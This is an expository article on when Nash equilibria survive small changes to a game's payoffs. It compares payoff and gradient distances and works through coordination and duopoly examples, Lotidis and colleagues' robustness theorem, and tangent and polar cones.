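# Strategic robustness of Nash equilibria and its relation to Kohlberg-Mertens stability

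## Equilibria, nearby games and three ways to survive a change

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can do better by switching while the others stay put. Some Nash equilibria are also strategically robust, meaning that the same strategies remain an equilibrium in every game close enough to the original. This property matters because people who apply game theory seldom know the payoffs exactly. An analyst who computes the equilibria of a written game needs to know which of them to rely on in the true game, whose payoffs differ a little.

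The errors have several sources. Dán (2025) mentions inaccurate modelling assumptions and payoffs that are not common knowledge among the players in the lecture slides *Computational Game Theory*. Some error is certain in empirical game-theoretic analysis, where researchers simulate a strategic situation and estimate a game from the results. In their survey of that field, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) warn that the simulator may only approximate the real situation and that the estimated game usually covers only some of the available strategies. The estimated payoffs also come from noisy or sparse data. Strategic robustness deals with errors in payoffs, but offers no protection against a strategy that the modeller left out.

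Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, study contests between an attacker and a defender of a computer network. Each payoff is estimated by averaging many runs of a simulator, and 50 attacker policies against 50 defender policies already make 2,500 pairs to estimate. They set out to sharpen an older result about errors in these estimates. If no estimated payoff is off by more than τ, then an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2τ-approximate equilibrium of the true one, meaning that no player can gain more than 2τ by switching. The factor of two arises because the estimate may put a player's equilibrium payoff τ too high and the payoff from some alternative τ too low.

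This guarantee is reassuring, but it is the same for every equilibrium of the estimated game, and it allows any of them to stop being an equilibrium. Someone who has to choose between equilibria, or who expects the players to notice small gains, needs to know more.

### Finite games and their equilibria

The standard definitions come from Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies. Each combination of pure strategies, one per player, gives every player a numerical payoff. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and a pure strategy is the special case that assigns probability 1 to one of them. A strategy profile lists one strategy per player, and a player's payoff from it is the expected payoff when all players randomise independently.

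Write uᵢ for the payoff to player i, and (yᵢ; x₋ᵢ) for the profile in which player i uses yᵢ while everyone else sticks to the profile x. Then x is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ; x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy yᵢ.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. He also gave a test that is easy to apply by hand. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the others' strategies. The test works because expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so a mixture can never earn more than the best pure strategy in it. In equilibrium, a player who mixes between two pure strategies must therefore earn the same from both.

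An equilibrium is strict if every unilateral deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, so the inequality above holds with ">" whenever yᵢ differs from xᵢ. Strict equilibria are always pure, because a player who mixes in equilibrium could switch to any pure strategy in the mixture without lowering their payoff.

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one combination of the other players' strategies. Nash used "dominates" for the stronger relation in which the better strategy gives a higher payoff in every case. No equilibrium can contain a strategy that is dominated in that sense, but equilibria can contain weakly dominated strategies. In Nash's sixth example, both players get 1 if they play (a, α) and 0 otherwise. The profile (b, β) is an equilibrium because a player who deviates alone still gets 0, but b and β are both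 weakly dominated. Nash labelled this equilibrium "an example of instability" without further comment. If player 1's payoff at (a, β) rises by 0.001, player 1 does better by switching from b to a. Dán compares this game with a modified copy in which the payoffs at (b, β) are negative, and there too each player would rather deviate.

### The coordination game

Even a game with two strategies per player can have equilibria that respond quite differently to error. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

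| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(T,L) is a strict equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 3 to 0. (B,R) is also strict, because a player who switches alone loses 1. Both players prefer (T,L), but neither can get there from (B,R) unless the other switches too.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let q be the probability that player 2 plays L. Player 1 earns 3q from T and 1 − q from B, and will mix only if these are equal, which gives q = 1/4. The game is symmetric, so player 1 must also play T with probability 1/4. Each player's expected payoff is 3/4, less than in either pure equilibrium.

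These are the only three equilibria. If q is above 1/4, player 1's only best reply is T, and player 2's only best reply to T is L, so the equilibrium is (T,L). If q is below 1/4, the same reasoning gives (B,R). If q is 1/4, player 2 is mixing and must therefore be indifferent, so player 1's probability must also be 1/4.

The players put only a quarter of the weight on the strategy with the larger prize because player 2's probabilities have to keep player 1 indifferent, regardless of what player 2 would like to get. Nash's fifth example also has two pure equilibria and one mixed, and he added that empirical tests showed a tendency toward one of the pure ones.

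### What "survives" can mean

Suppose the analyst has made a small mistake, and player 1's true payoff at (T,L) is 3.1. Both pure equilibria remain, because player 1 still prefers 3.1 to 0 at (T,L) and 1 to 0 at (B,R). In the mixed equilibrium, only player 2's strategy changes. Player 1 is now indifferent when 3.1q = 1 − q, so q falls from 0.25 to 1/4.1, or about 0.244. Player 1's probability of T stays at 0.25 because it depends on player 2's payoffs, which have not changed.

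If the players keep using the old mixed profile in the true game, player 1 earns 0.775 from T and 0.75 from B, so the mixture earns 0.75625 and player 1 could gain 0.01875 by always playing T. The general bound of 2τ allows a gain of up to 0.2 here. Lanier and colleagues get a tighter bound by weighting each payoff error by the probability that the opponent's equilibrium strategy gives to that cell. The error of 0.1 is in column L, which player 2 plays a quarter of the time, so it counts as 0.025 and their bound is 0.05. On three synthetic games of their own, their bounds were four to six times tighter than the standard one. Because player 1 can gain by deviating, the old profile is no longer an equilibrium, but there is a new equilibrium close to it.

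Whether the mixed equilibrium has survived depends on the definition of survival. Under the strictest definition, the same profile must be an equilibrium of every nearby game. Equilibria that meet this requirement are called strategically robust. Both pure equilibria of the coordination game are strategically robust, because a player who deviates from them loses 3 or 1, and a small error in the payoffs cannot offset that loss. The mixed equilibrium is not strategically robust, because changing player 1's payoff at (T,L) from 3 to 3 + δ changes the required q from 1/4 to 1/(4 + δ) for any nonzero δ.

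A weaker requirement lets the players adjust slightly, as long as every nearby game has some equilibrium close to the original one. An equilibrium that meets this requirement is called essential. The mixed equilibrium meets it because 1/(4 + δ) tends to 1/4 as δ shrinks, and even if all eight payoffs change at once, the two probabilities vary continuously with the payoffs near this game. The pure equilibria are also essential because they remain equilibria in every nearby game.

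In some games, no single equilibrium stays close to an equilibrium under every small change in payoffs. In Nash's fourth example, each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does, so nobody has a reason to switch and every profile is an equilibrium. If we add 0.001 to player 1's payoffs from strategy a, player 1 plays a in every equilibrium, and if we add it to the payoffs from b instead, player 1 always plays b. No single profile is close to an equilibrium in both altered games.

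A still weaker requirement is that every small change leave some equilibrium close to a given *set* of equilibria. The set of all equilibria often meets this requirement, so the aim is to find a smallest set that does. In Nash's fourth example, even the smallest set is unhelpfully large. It must include every profile, because for any profile, some small change in payoffs makes that profile, or one very close to it, the only equilibrium. If player 1 also has a third strategy c whose payoff is always −1, the smallest set consists of the profiles in which player 1 never uses c. An analyst who knows only this can predict that player 1 will avoid c, but not how player 1 will choose between a and b.

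Wen-Tsün Wu and Jia-He Jiang introduced essential equilibria for finite games in 1962. *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games*, a later continuation of their article, also covers games in which the available strategies vary along with the payoffs. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens moved from single equilibria to sets, with several versions of stability. KM-stable sets have to withstand trembles, which are small probabilities that a player does something unintended, while hyperstable sets have to withstand changes in the payoffs. Strategic robustness is the strictest of the three concepts and the most recent to be named. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) call an equilibrium strategically robust if it "remains an equilibrium in any slightly perturbed, nearby game", and they describe this as considerably stronger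 than Wu and Jiang's requirement.

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the similar term "strategically robust equilibrium" for a different idea. In that equilibrium, each player picks the strategy with the best worst-case payoff when the opponents may stray up to a set distance from their expected play. The uncertainty is about the opponents' behaviour rather than the payoffs.

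### Continuous games and payoff gradients

Lotidis and colleagues work with continuous games, in which each player chooses a point from a continuum instead of an item from a list. Player i picks an action xᵢ from a set Xᵢ that is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). The payoff uᵢ depends smoothly on everyone's actions. The definition of Nash equilibrium is unchanged.

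What is new is that one can ask how fast a player's payoff changes as that player's action moves slightly, with the other actions held still. The answer is the gradient of uᵢ with respect to the player's own action,

vᵢ(x) = ∇ₓᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ; x₋ᵢ).

Whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium does not depend on how a player's payoff would change if the others acted differently. Such changes can matter a great deal to the player, but the player cannot exploit them by deviating alone.

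*A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) includes competition between producers among its examples. Suppose two firms produce quantities x₁ and x₂ of the same good at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 10 − x₁ − x₂. Firm 1 earns x₁(10 − x₁ − x₂) − x₁, so its gradient is 9 − 2x₁ − x₂, and firm 2's is 9 − x₁ − 2x₂. If each firm can produce up to 5 units, the equilibrium is (3, 3), where both gradients are zero. Raising firm 1's unit cost to 1.1 moves the equilibrium to about (2.93, 3.03). If neither firm can produce more than 2 units, the equilibrium is (2, 2), where each gradient is 3 and both firms would like to expand but cannot. Raising firm 1's unit cost to 1.1 then lowers its gradient to 2.9, so the firm would still like to expand and the equilibrium stays at (2, 2). The capacity limit keeps the equilibrium in place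 here, as the payoff gap does at a strict equilibrium of a finite game.

In both versions of this example, each firm's payoff is concave in its own quantity, which means the gradient never increases as the firm produces more. In such games, the gradients are enough to identify the equilibria. A point x is an equilibrium exactly when no player can raise their payoff by moving in a permitted direction. In symbols, ⟨vᵢ(x), yᵢ − xᵢ⟩ ≤ 0 for every player i and every action yᵢ, where the brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Without concavity, a continuous game may have no Nash equilibrium, so Lotidis and colleagues study local equilibria, from which no player can gain by a small move.

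A finite game with mixed strategies fits this description, as *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) shows. The action set Xᵢ is the compact, convex set of all probability distributions over player i's pure strategies. The payoff is the expected payoff, which is linear in the player's own probabilities, so the gradient is the list of what each pure strategy would earn against the others' current strategies. Linearity also makes every payoff concave in the player's own strategy, so local and ordinary equilibria are the same.

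In the coordination game, if player 1 plays T with probability p and player 2 plays L with probability q, player 1's payoff is 3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Its gradient with respect to the probabilities of T and B is (3q, 1 − q). At (T,L) the gradient is (3, 0), so moving probability w from T to B lowers the payoff by 3w. At (B,R) it is (0, 1), so moving w from B to T lowers the payoff by w. At the mixed equilibrium it is (0.75, 0.75), so moving probability in either direction doesn't change the payoff. If the 3 becomes 3.1, the gradient at the same mixed profile becomes (0.775, 0.75), and moving w from B to T raises the payoff by 0.025w.

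## Choosing how to measure the distance between two games

A strategically robust equilibrium must survive in every game within some positive distance of the original, so whether an equilibrium is robust can depend on how we measure distance. The choice of measure matters little in finite games, but in continuous games no equilibrium is robust under the most natural measure.

That natural choice is to compare payoffs. Take two games with the same players and actions, and write uᵢ for player i's payoff in the original and ũᵢ for the payoff in the altered game. The payoff distance is the largest gap between the two, over all players i and all strategy profiles x:

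payoff distance = max |uᵢ(x) − ũᵢ(x)|.

The alternative is to compare gradients. Let v(x) list every player's payoff gradient at x, each taken with respect to that player's own action, and let ṽ(x) be the same list for the altered game. Then

gradient distance = max ‖v(x) − ṽ(x)‖,

where the maximum is over all profiles x and the bars stand for the size of a vector. One can take the vector's ordinary length or its largest entry as its size. Switching between them changes the distance by at most a constant factor.

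In the example of two competing producers, suppose each firm can produce up to 5 units and firm 1's unit cost rises from 1 to 1.1. Firm 1's profit falls by 0.1x₁, which is at most 0.5, so the payoff distance is 0.5. The gradient of its profit falls by 0.1 everywhere, so the gradient distance is 0.1. Both distances shrink as the cost error shrinks. But when a change in payoffs is small and steep, the payoff distance is small while the gradient distance is large.

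### How a tiny change can destroy any equilibrium

Consider a single player who picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. The only equilibrium is x = 1. Now subtract

ε·exp(2(x − 1)/ε)

from the payoff, where ε is a small positive number. At x = 1 this correction equals ε, and it fades quickly to the left. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.1 at x = 1, about 0.014 at x = 0.9 and less than 0.00001 at x = 0.5. No payoff changes by more than ε.

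The slope of the new payoff is 1 − 2·exp(2(x − 1)/ε). At x = 1 the slope is −1, so the player gains by choosing a smaller number. The slope is zero where the exponential equals 1/2, so the new optimum is x = 1 − (ε/2)·ln 2.

| Payoff distance ε | Slope at x = 1 | New optimum | Gain from moving there | Gradient distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.9653 | 0.0153 | 2 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 0.9965 | 0.0015 | 2 |
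| 0.001 | −1 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 2 |

However small ε is, x = 1 stops being an equilibrium. Lotidis and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Proposition 1: for every equilibrium x\* of any continuous game, there is another game, as close as one likes in payoff distance, in which x\* is not an equilibrium. The proof uses one of two corrections, depending on the equilibrium.

Suppose first that some player i has an action pᵢ such that moving towards it lowers the player's payoff at a positive rate, so that ⟨vᵢ(x\*), pᵢ − xᵢ\*⟩ < 0. The altered payoff for that player is

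ũᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) − ε·exp(2⟨vᵢ(x\*), xᵢ − xᵢ\*⟩/ε),

and everyone else's payoff stays the same. Since x\* is an equilibrium, the product inside the exponential is never positive. The exponential is therefore at most 1, and the payoff changes by at most ε. Differentiating at x\* gives vᵢ(x\*) − 2vᵢ(x\*) = −vᵢ(x\*), so the correction exactly reverses the player's gradient. Moving towards pᵢ used to cost the player something and now brings a gain.

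The gradient distance between the two games is 2‖vᵢ(x\*)‖ for every ε. By Lotidis and colleagues' own formula, the altered gradient keeps its original size and only changes sign, although they remark that it can become arbitrarily large. A fixed distance is enough for their argument, because if the altered game always lies at distance 2, it cannot count against an equilibrium that only has to survive within distance 1.

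The exponential correction does nothing when every player's payoff is flat at the equilibrium, meaning that ⟨v(x\*), x − x\*⟩ = 0 for every profile x. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is like this, and so is the producers' equilibrium at (3, 3). In these cases a linear correction is enough. Choose a player i, an action pᵢ and a vector yᵢ with ⟨yᵢ, pᵢ − xᵢ\*⟩ > 0, and let

ũᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + ε⟨yᵢ, xᵢ − xᵢ\*⟩ / (Dᵢ‖yᵢ‖),

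where Dᵢ is the greatest distance between two of the player's actions. Dividing by Dᵢ‖yᵢ‖ keeps the change in payoff within ε. For firm 1, whose output ranges from 0 to 5, taking ε = 0.05 adds 0.01(x₁ − 3) to profit. That is a subsidy of one hundredth per unit, apart from a constant. At (3, 3) the firm's gradient rises from 0 to 0.01 and the firm wants to produce more. Here the gradient distance is only 0.01, and it shrinks along with ε, so (3, 3) is not strategically robust by either measure.

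If a player's payoff is concave in the player's own action, it stays concave after either correction. Considering only concave games therefore doesn't fix the problem with payoff distance.

### Short deviations

Payoff distance fails because it allows the same error for a short deviation as for a long one. If each payoff may be off by ε, the gain from any deviation may be off by 2ε. Yet in a continuous game, a very short deviation lowers the player's payoff very little. In the example, moving from 1 to 1 − h lowers it by only h, so for any ε there are deviations whose loss is smaller than the permitted error.

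The bound can instead be placed on gradients, so that the gradients of the two games differ by at most η. The payoff difference between two of a player's actions is the integral of the gradient along the line between them, so the gain from a deviation of length h differs by at most ηh between the games. Moving from 1 to 1 − h lowers the player's payoff by h in the original game. Since this loss and the bound ηh both shrink in proportion to h, a perturbation with η below 1 cannot make the move profitable, and the equilibrium can survive.

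### The right distance depends on the question

The exponential correction removes the equilibrium at x = 1 but creates another close to it. Every small payoff change in that example keeps the optimum near 1. If a change of at most ε makes x the new optimum, the altered payoff at x must be at least the altered payoff at 1. The first is at most x + ε and the second is at least 1 − ε, so x is at least 1 − 2ε. The optimum at 1 is therefore essential under payoff distance, even though it is not strategically robust under it.

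The same contrast holds far more widely. Carbonell-Nicolau (2010), in *Essential equilibria in normal-form games*, measures distance by adding up each player's largest payoff change, and finds that in typical games of a broad class every equilibrium is essential, meaning that it survives small payoff changes if the players may adjust their strategies slightly. With nearly the same measure of distance, no equilibrium survives if the players must keep their strategies fixed.

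Payoff distance is also a good measure for someone who accepts approximate equilibria, because of the 2τ guarantee described earlier. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) derives that guarantee from the fact that every profile's regret, the most any player could gain by deviating alone, changes by at most twice the payoff distance. In the example with ε = 0.1, a player who stays at x = 1 forgoes 0.0153, well below the guaranteed maximum of 0.2.

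The guarantee also covers profiles that were only approximate equilibria to begin with. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) show in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that the errors add. Suppose an algorithm stops at a profile where nobody can gain more than 0.01 in the estimated game, and each estimated payoff is within 0.05 of the truth. Then nobody can gain more than 2 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11 in the true game.

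Even gradient distance is too coarse to show whether an equilibrium such as (3, 3) moves only slightly and remains the only one in its neighbourhood, because a small ripple in a gradient can make it cross zero several times. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) therefore also requires the second derivatives of the two games to be close. Its result covers equilibria where every gradient is zero, each player's payoff curves downwards in the player's own action, and the matrix of the gradients' derivatives is invertible. If the changes in the gradients and second derivatives are small enough, there is exactly one such equilibrium near the old one. The producers' game meets these conditions. Its matrix has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) and determinant 3, and raising firm 1's cost to 1.1 moved its equilibrium only slightly.

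### Why finite games escape

In a finite game with mixed strategies, players can also make tiny deviations by shifting a small probability w from one pure strategy to another. But Proposition 1 does not apply if the altered game must also be finite. At (T,L) in the coordination game, shifting w from T to B lowers player 1's expected payoff by 3w. If each entry in the payoff table changes by at most τ, this loss changes by at most 2τw. Both amounts are proportional to w, so a small τ cannot make a shift of any size profitable.

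Destroying (T,L) with the exponential correction would require subtracting ε·exp(−6(1 − p)/ε) from player 1's payoff, where p is the probability of T. Expected payoffs are linear in p and this expression is not, so no payoff table for the same strategies can produce it. Lotidis and colleagues note that such changes are impossible in finite games and accept payoff distance as a valid measure there.

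The two distances nearly coincide in finite games, where the gradient entries are expected payoffs. If every payoff in the table changes by at most τ, so does every gradient entry, because an average of changes cannot exceed the largest of them. Conversely, every payoff in the table is a gradient entry at some pure profile. The two distances are therefore equal if we measure a vector by its largest entry. If we use Euclidean length instead, the gradient distance in a game with two players and two strategies each is between one and two times the payoff distance, because the gradients have four entries in all.

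The linear correction, by contrast, keeps a finite game finite. Adding 0.01 to both of player 1's payoffs from T is enough to make the original mixed equilibrium no longer an equilibrium. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) accordingly identifies strict equilibria as the only equilibria of finite games that small perturbations leave unchanged.

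A strict equilibrium can still be fragile in practice, since the definition requires only *some* positive distance. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives an example with a small parameter, set to 0.01 here.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0.01, 2 |

The only equilibrium is (B,B), and it is strict, but player 1 would lose just 0.01 by switching to A. If the true payoff is −0.01 instead of 0.01, player 1 prefers to switch, so (B,B) is no longer an equilibrium. In the new equilibrium player 1 plays A two thirds of the time, far from the old strategy of always playing B. Measuring gradients instead of payoffs makes no difference here, because the gradient entry changes by the same 0.02.

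For games played in stages, one can narrow the set of permitted changes further by allowing changes only to the payoffs at the end of play.

### Harmless changes that look large

Some changes to a game have no effect on its equilibria but may still be large under a given distance. The simplest such change adds an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. For example, player 1 in the coordination game might receive an extra 5 whenever player 2 plays R, and player 2 an extra 5 whenever player 1 plays B.

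| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 5 | 6, 6 |

The payoff distance from the original is 5. But nobody can earn the extra 5 by changing their own strategy, so the three equilibria stay the same, including the mixed one with probability 1/4. The players used to be better off at (T,L) and are now better off at (B,R). *Flows and Decompositions of Games* calls this part of the payoffs "nonstrategic" because it affects the efficiency of equilibria without affecting which profiles are equilibria.

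In a continuous game, adding a function of the others' actions to a player's payoff doesn't change that player's gradient, so the gradient distance is zero. But in the finite game, if player 2 plays R, the extra 5 raises both entries of player 1's gradient by 5, so comparing the gradients entry by entry gives a distance of 5. The difference between the two entries is unchanged, and only that difference matters when player 1 shifts probability from one strategy to the other.

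Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo avoid this problem with a distance for finite games that they call the maximum pairwise difference. They compute the deviator's gain in each game for every unilateral deviation from every pure profile. The distance is the largest difference between the two games' gains from the same deviation. It is zero for the two tables above, and 0.1 if player 1's payoff at (T,L) is 3.1 instead of 3. It is at most twice the payoff distance. They were studying how players learn, a separate line of work that also led to comparing incentives rather than payoffs.

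Rescaling is harder to deal with. If we write the coordination game in cents instead of dollars, the 3 becomes 300 and the payoff distance between the two versions is 297. The gradient distance and the maximum pairwise difference are just as misleading. Whether an equilibrium is robust doesn't change, because an equilibrium that is robust to an error of one dollar is also robust to an error of 100 cents. But the numerical values depend on the units, so an analyst should fix the units before comparing games. If player 1's payoffs are in cents and player 2's are in dollars, player 1's errors will dominate the maximum. Gradients also depend on the units of the actions. Measuring a firm's output in thousands instead of single units multiplies its gradient by a thousand without changing its payoffs.

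Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considers rules that replace each payoff in a table by a function of that payoff, where the function may differ between players and between cells. The paper shows that the only such rules that preserve the equilibria of every game multiply each player's payoffs by a positive constant and add amounts that depend only on the other players' strategies. Each player's constant must be the same throughout the table. If we double player 1's payoffs in column L only, the coordination game keeps its pure equilibria, but its mixed equilibrium now requires player 2 to play L with probability 1/7.

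Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, define a distance that is unaffected by both kinds of harmless change. They first subtract from each payoff the average over the player's own strategies, holding the others' strategies fixed. In the coordination game this turns player 1's payoffs into 1.5 and −0.5 in the top row and −1.5 and 0.5 in the bottom row. They then scale each player's numbers so that the squares sum to 1, and measure the angle between the results for the two games. Switching from dollars to cents gives an angle of zero, and raising the 3 to 3.1 gives about 0.56 degrees.

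This distance is undefined when a player is indifferent between all their strategies whatever the others do, as in Nash's fourth example. Subtracting the averages leaves only zeros, which have no direction. Marris and colleagues suggest treating such payoffs as perpendicular to all others, which puts them 90 degrees away from even the slightest modification. That seems reasonable, because a tiny change to that game completely altered its equilibria. Angles are less convenient for judging robustness, though, because the analyst's error estimates are usually in units of payoff.

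All the distances discussed here can also exaggerate a change by counting parts of the game that don't affect the equilibrium in question. Raising both payoffs at (B,R) from 1 to 100 gives a payoff distance of 99, but (T,L) remains an equilibrium because neither player can move the outcome from (T,L) to (B,R) by deviating alone.

### Is gradient distance too lenient?

One might object that gradient distance makes equilibria robust simply by excluding the changes that would upset them. Lotidis and colleagues adopted it after finding that no equilibrium is robust under payoff distance, and gradient distance rules out the exponential correction.

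The objection has some force, because steep changes can arise in practice. In the producers' game with a capacity of 2 units each, both firms produce 2 and would like to produce more. Suppose the modeller has overlooked the wear on firm 1's machines near full capacity, which costs the firm 0.1·exp(60(x₁ − 2)). This cost is 0.1 at 2 units, against a profit of 10, and only 0.005 at 1.95 units, so a modeller could easily miss it. But it changes the firm's gradient at (2, 2) from 3 to −3, and the firm cuts its output to about 1.989. The gradient distance between the games with and without this cost is 6, so showing that the equilibrium is robust within any smaller distance doesn't rule out the effect of such a cost.

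But equilibrium depends on incentives, which the gradients capture in full, and the wear greatly changes firm 1's incentives near full capacity. Payoff distance treats the wear as small because it barely reduces total profit, but the firm decides whether to make the last hundredth of a unit by what it adds to profit, not by the total. Gradient distance still rules out some equilibria. The small subsidy that upset (3, 3) is also small by this measure, and the geometric test in the next section rules out every equilibrium in the interior of the players' action sets.

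This reply justifies gradient distance as a measure of how far incentives have changed, but it gives no reason to think that the errors in a particular model are small by that measure. To show that they are, the analyst needs evidence about slopes, which simulations that estimate payoffs one profile at a time do not provide directly. In the producers' example, the wear is irrelevant if a forecast of output within 0.05 is good enough, but it matters if a regulator's plan relies on firm 1 running at exactly full capacity.

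A bound on payoff errors sometimes implies a bound on slope errors. Suppose a player's action is a single number, the error in the payoff is at most ε, and the slope of that error changes by at most K per unit of action. Comparing the error at two points a distance h apart shows that its slope is at most 2ε/h + Kh/2. Choosing h = 2√(ε/K) makes this bound 2√(εK), if the range of actions is at least twice as long as h. With ε = 0.0001 and K = 1, the slope is off by at most 0.02. The payoff of the player who earned x would then still have a slope of at least 0.98 at x = 1, so the player would stay there. The argument does not cover the exponential correction, because its K is 4/ε, which grows as the correction shrinks. An analyst who can rule out such sharp bends in the payoffs can therefore use payoff data to establish strategic robustness.

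## Testing whether the same equilibrium survives

Lotidis and colleagues call an equilibrium x\* strategically robust if there is some ε > 0 such that x\* is also an equilibrium of every game whose gradient distance from the original is less than ε. These games have the same players and action sets as the original, but the payoffs of any number of players may differ in any way that keeps the gradients this close. "Equilibrium" here means a local equilibrium, from which no player can gain by a small move.

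Checking this definition directly would mean examining infinitely many games. Theorem 1 of the same paper replaces them with a condition on the original game at the single point x\*. The equilibrium is strategically robust if and only if there is a number m > 0 such that

⟨v(x\*), z⟩ ≤ −m‖z‖ for every feasible direction z.

If only one player moves, the product on the left is the rate at which that player's payoff changes, and ‖z‖ is the length of the move. The condition therefore requires every short move to lower the mover's payoff by at least about m per unit of length. An ordinary equilibrium requires only that the product is never positive.

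The condition is easy to check when each player picks a number between two limits. In equilibrium, every player must be at a limit, and each player's payoff must rise toward that limit with a nonzero slope. The largest possible m is the smallest of these slopes in absolute value. If the two competing producers can each make at most 2 units, both make 2 in equilibrium and both slopes are 3, so m = 3.

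### Tangent and polar cones

The theorem defines feasible directions using the tangent cone, which consists of all rays that start at x\* and pass through another point of the action set, together with the limits of these rays. The polar cone consists of all vectors y such that ⟨y, z⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in the tangent cone. In a plane, these are the vectors that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every feasible direction.

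With capacities of 2, the two cones at the producers' equilibrium look like this:

```
 firm 2's output
   |
   |            ^
   |            |     /  gradient (3, 3)
   |            |    /
   |            |   /     POLAR CONE
   |            |  /      (both entries ≥ 0)
   |            | /
 2 +------------*------------->
   |            | (2, 2)
   |  TANGENT   |
   |  CONE      |
   |  (both     |
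   |  entries   |
   |  ≤ 0)      |
   +------------+-------------- firm 1's output
   0            2
```

From (2, 2) the firms can only cut output, so no feasible direction has a positive entry, and the polar cone is the quarter of the plane where both entries are nonnegative. At any equilibrium, the gradient v(x\*) lies in the polar cone. By an equivalent form of Theorem 1, the equilibrium is strategically robust if and only if the gradient lies in the *interior* of the polar cone, where a small change cannot push it out. The smallest change that makes the gradient (3, 3) leave the interior is lowering one of its entries to zero, a change of 3.

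Lotidis and colleagues distinguish four positions that an equilibrium can have, and the producers' game yields all four as the capacities vary.

| Capacities | Equilibrium | Gradient | Position | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | interior | no |
| 2 and 5 | (2, 3.5) | (1.5, 0) | edge | no |
| 3 and 3 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | corner, gradient on the boundary of the polar cone | no |
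| 2 and 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | corner, gradient inside the polar cone | yes |

With capacities of 2 and 5, firm 1 is at its limit, but firm 2 can raise or lower its output. The polar cone is then the ray of vectors (t, 0) with t ≥ 0, which has no interior in the plane. Raising firm 2's unit cost by 0.1 lowers its output to 3.45, while firm 1 stays at 2. Robustness requires every player to keep the same strategy, so one player who can adjust in both directions is enough to rule it out.

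With capacities of 3 and 3, the polar cone is as wide as before, but the gradient is at its tip. A small subsidy does not change output because the firms cannot expand, but any increase in a firm's unit cost makes it cut its output. If both capacities equal C, with C below 3, each gradient is 9 − 3C. The equilibrium can therefore withstand a change of up to 3 when C = 2, but only up to 0.3 when C = 2.9.

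Some action sets have boundaries without corners. Suppose a single player picks a point in a disc of radius 1 and earns its horizontal coordinate x₁. The optimum is (1, 0), where the boundary is vertical. The tangent cone there includes the directions straight up and straight down, and the payoff has zero slope in both. Adding 0.01x₂ to the payoff moves the optimum to about (0.99995, 0.01). No point of a disc is robust, even though every point on its rim is an extreme point, meaning that it does not lie between two other points of the set. Lotidis and colleagues describe robust equilibria as extreme points, but the tangent cone must also be pointed, meaning that it contains no complete line.

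### Proof of the theorem and the size of the tolerance

The tolerance of an equilibrium is the largest distance d such that the equilibrium survives in every game less than d away. It equals the best possible m in Theorem 1, written m\*, which is the smallest value of −⟨v(x\*), z⟩ among feasible directions z of length 1. A smallest value exists because these directions form a closed and bounded set, on which the product varies continuously. So if −⟨v(x\*), z⟩ is positive for every such z, m\* is positive too.

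The measure of a gradient's size has to match the measure of a move's length, so that a gradient's size is the largest inner product it can have with a move of length 1. Euclidean length can be used for both. If an analyst measures gradients by their largest entry in absolute value, the matching length of a move is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

**Step 1: the equilibrium survives in every game closer than m\*.** Suppose the gradients of the altered game differ from the originals by at most η, where η < m\*. Then for every feasible direction z,

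⟨ṽ(x\*), z⟩ ≤ −m\*‖z‖ + η‖z‖ = −(m\* − η)‖z‖.

A player who moves alone by a short distance h therefore loses at least (m\* − η)h in payoff, apart from an error that shrinks faster than h. For small enough h, the error is smaller than this loss, so no short move is profitable and x\* is still a local equilibrium.

The margin m\* − η keeps the altered gradient in the interior of the polar cone, not just on its boundary, so the theorem holds without concavity. In their proof, Lotidis and colleagues note only that the altered gradient lies in the polar cone and conclude that x\* is an equilibrium. That inference holds for concave payoffs but not in general. A player who earns x² on [0, 1], for example, has zero slope at x = 0, so the gradient lies in the polar cone, yet 0 is the player's worst choice. Lotidis and colleagues themselves point out that the polar-cone condition does not guarantee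 a local equilibrium.

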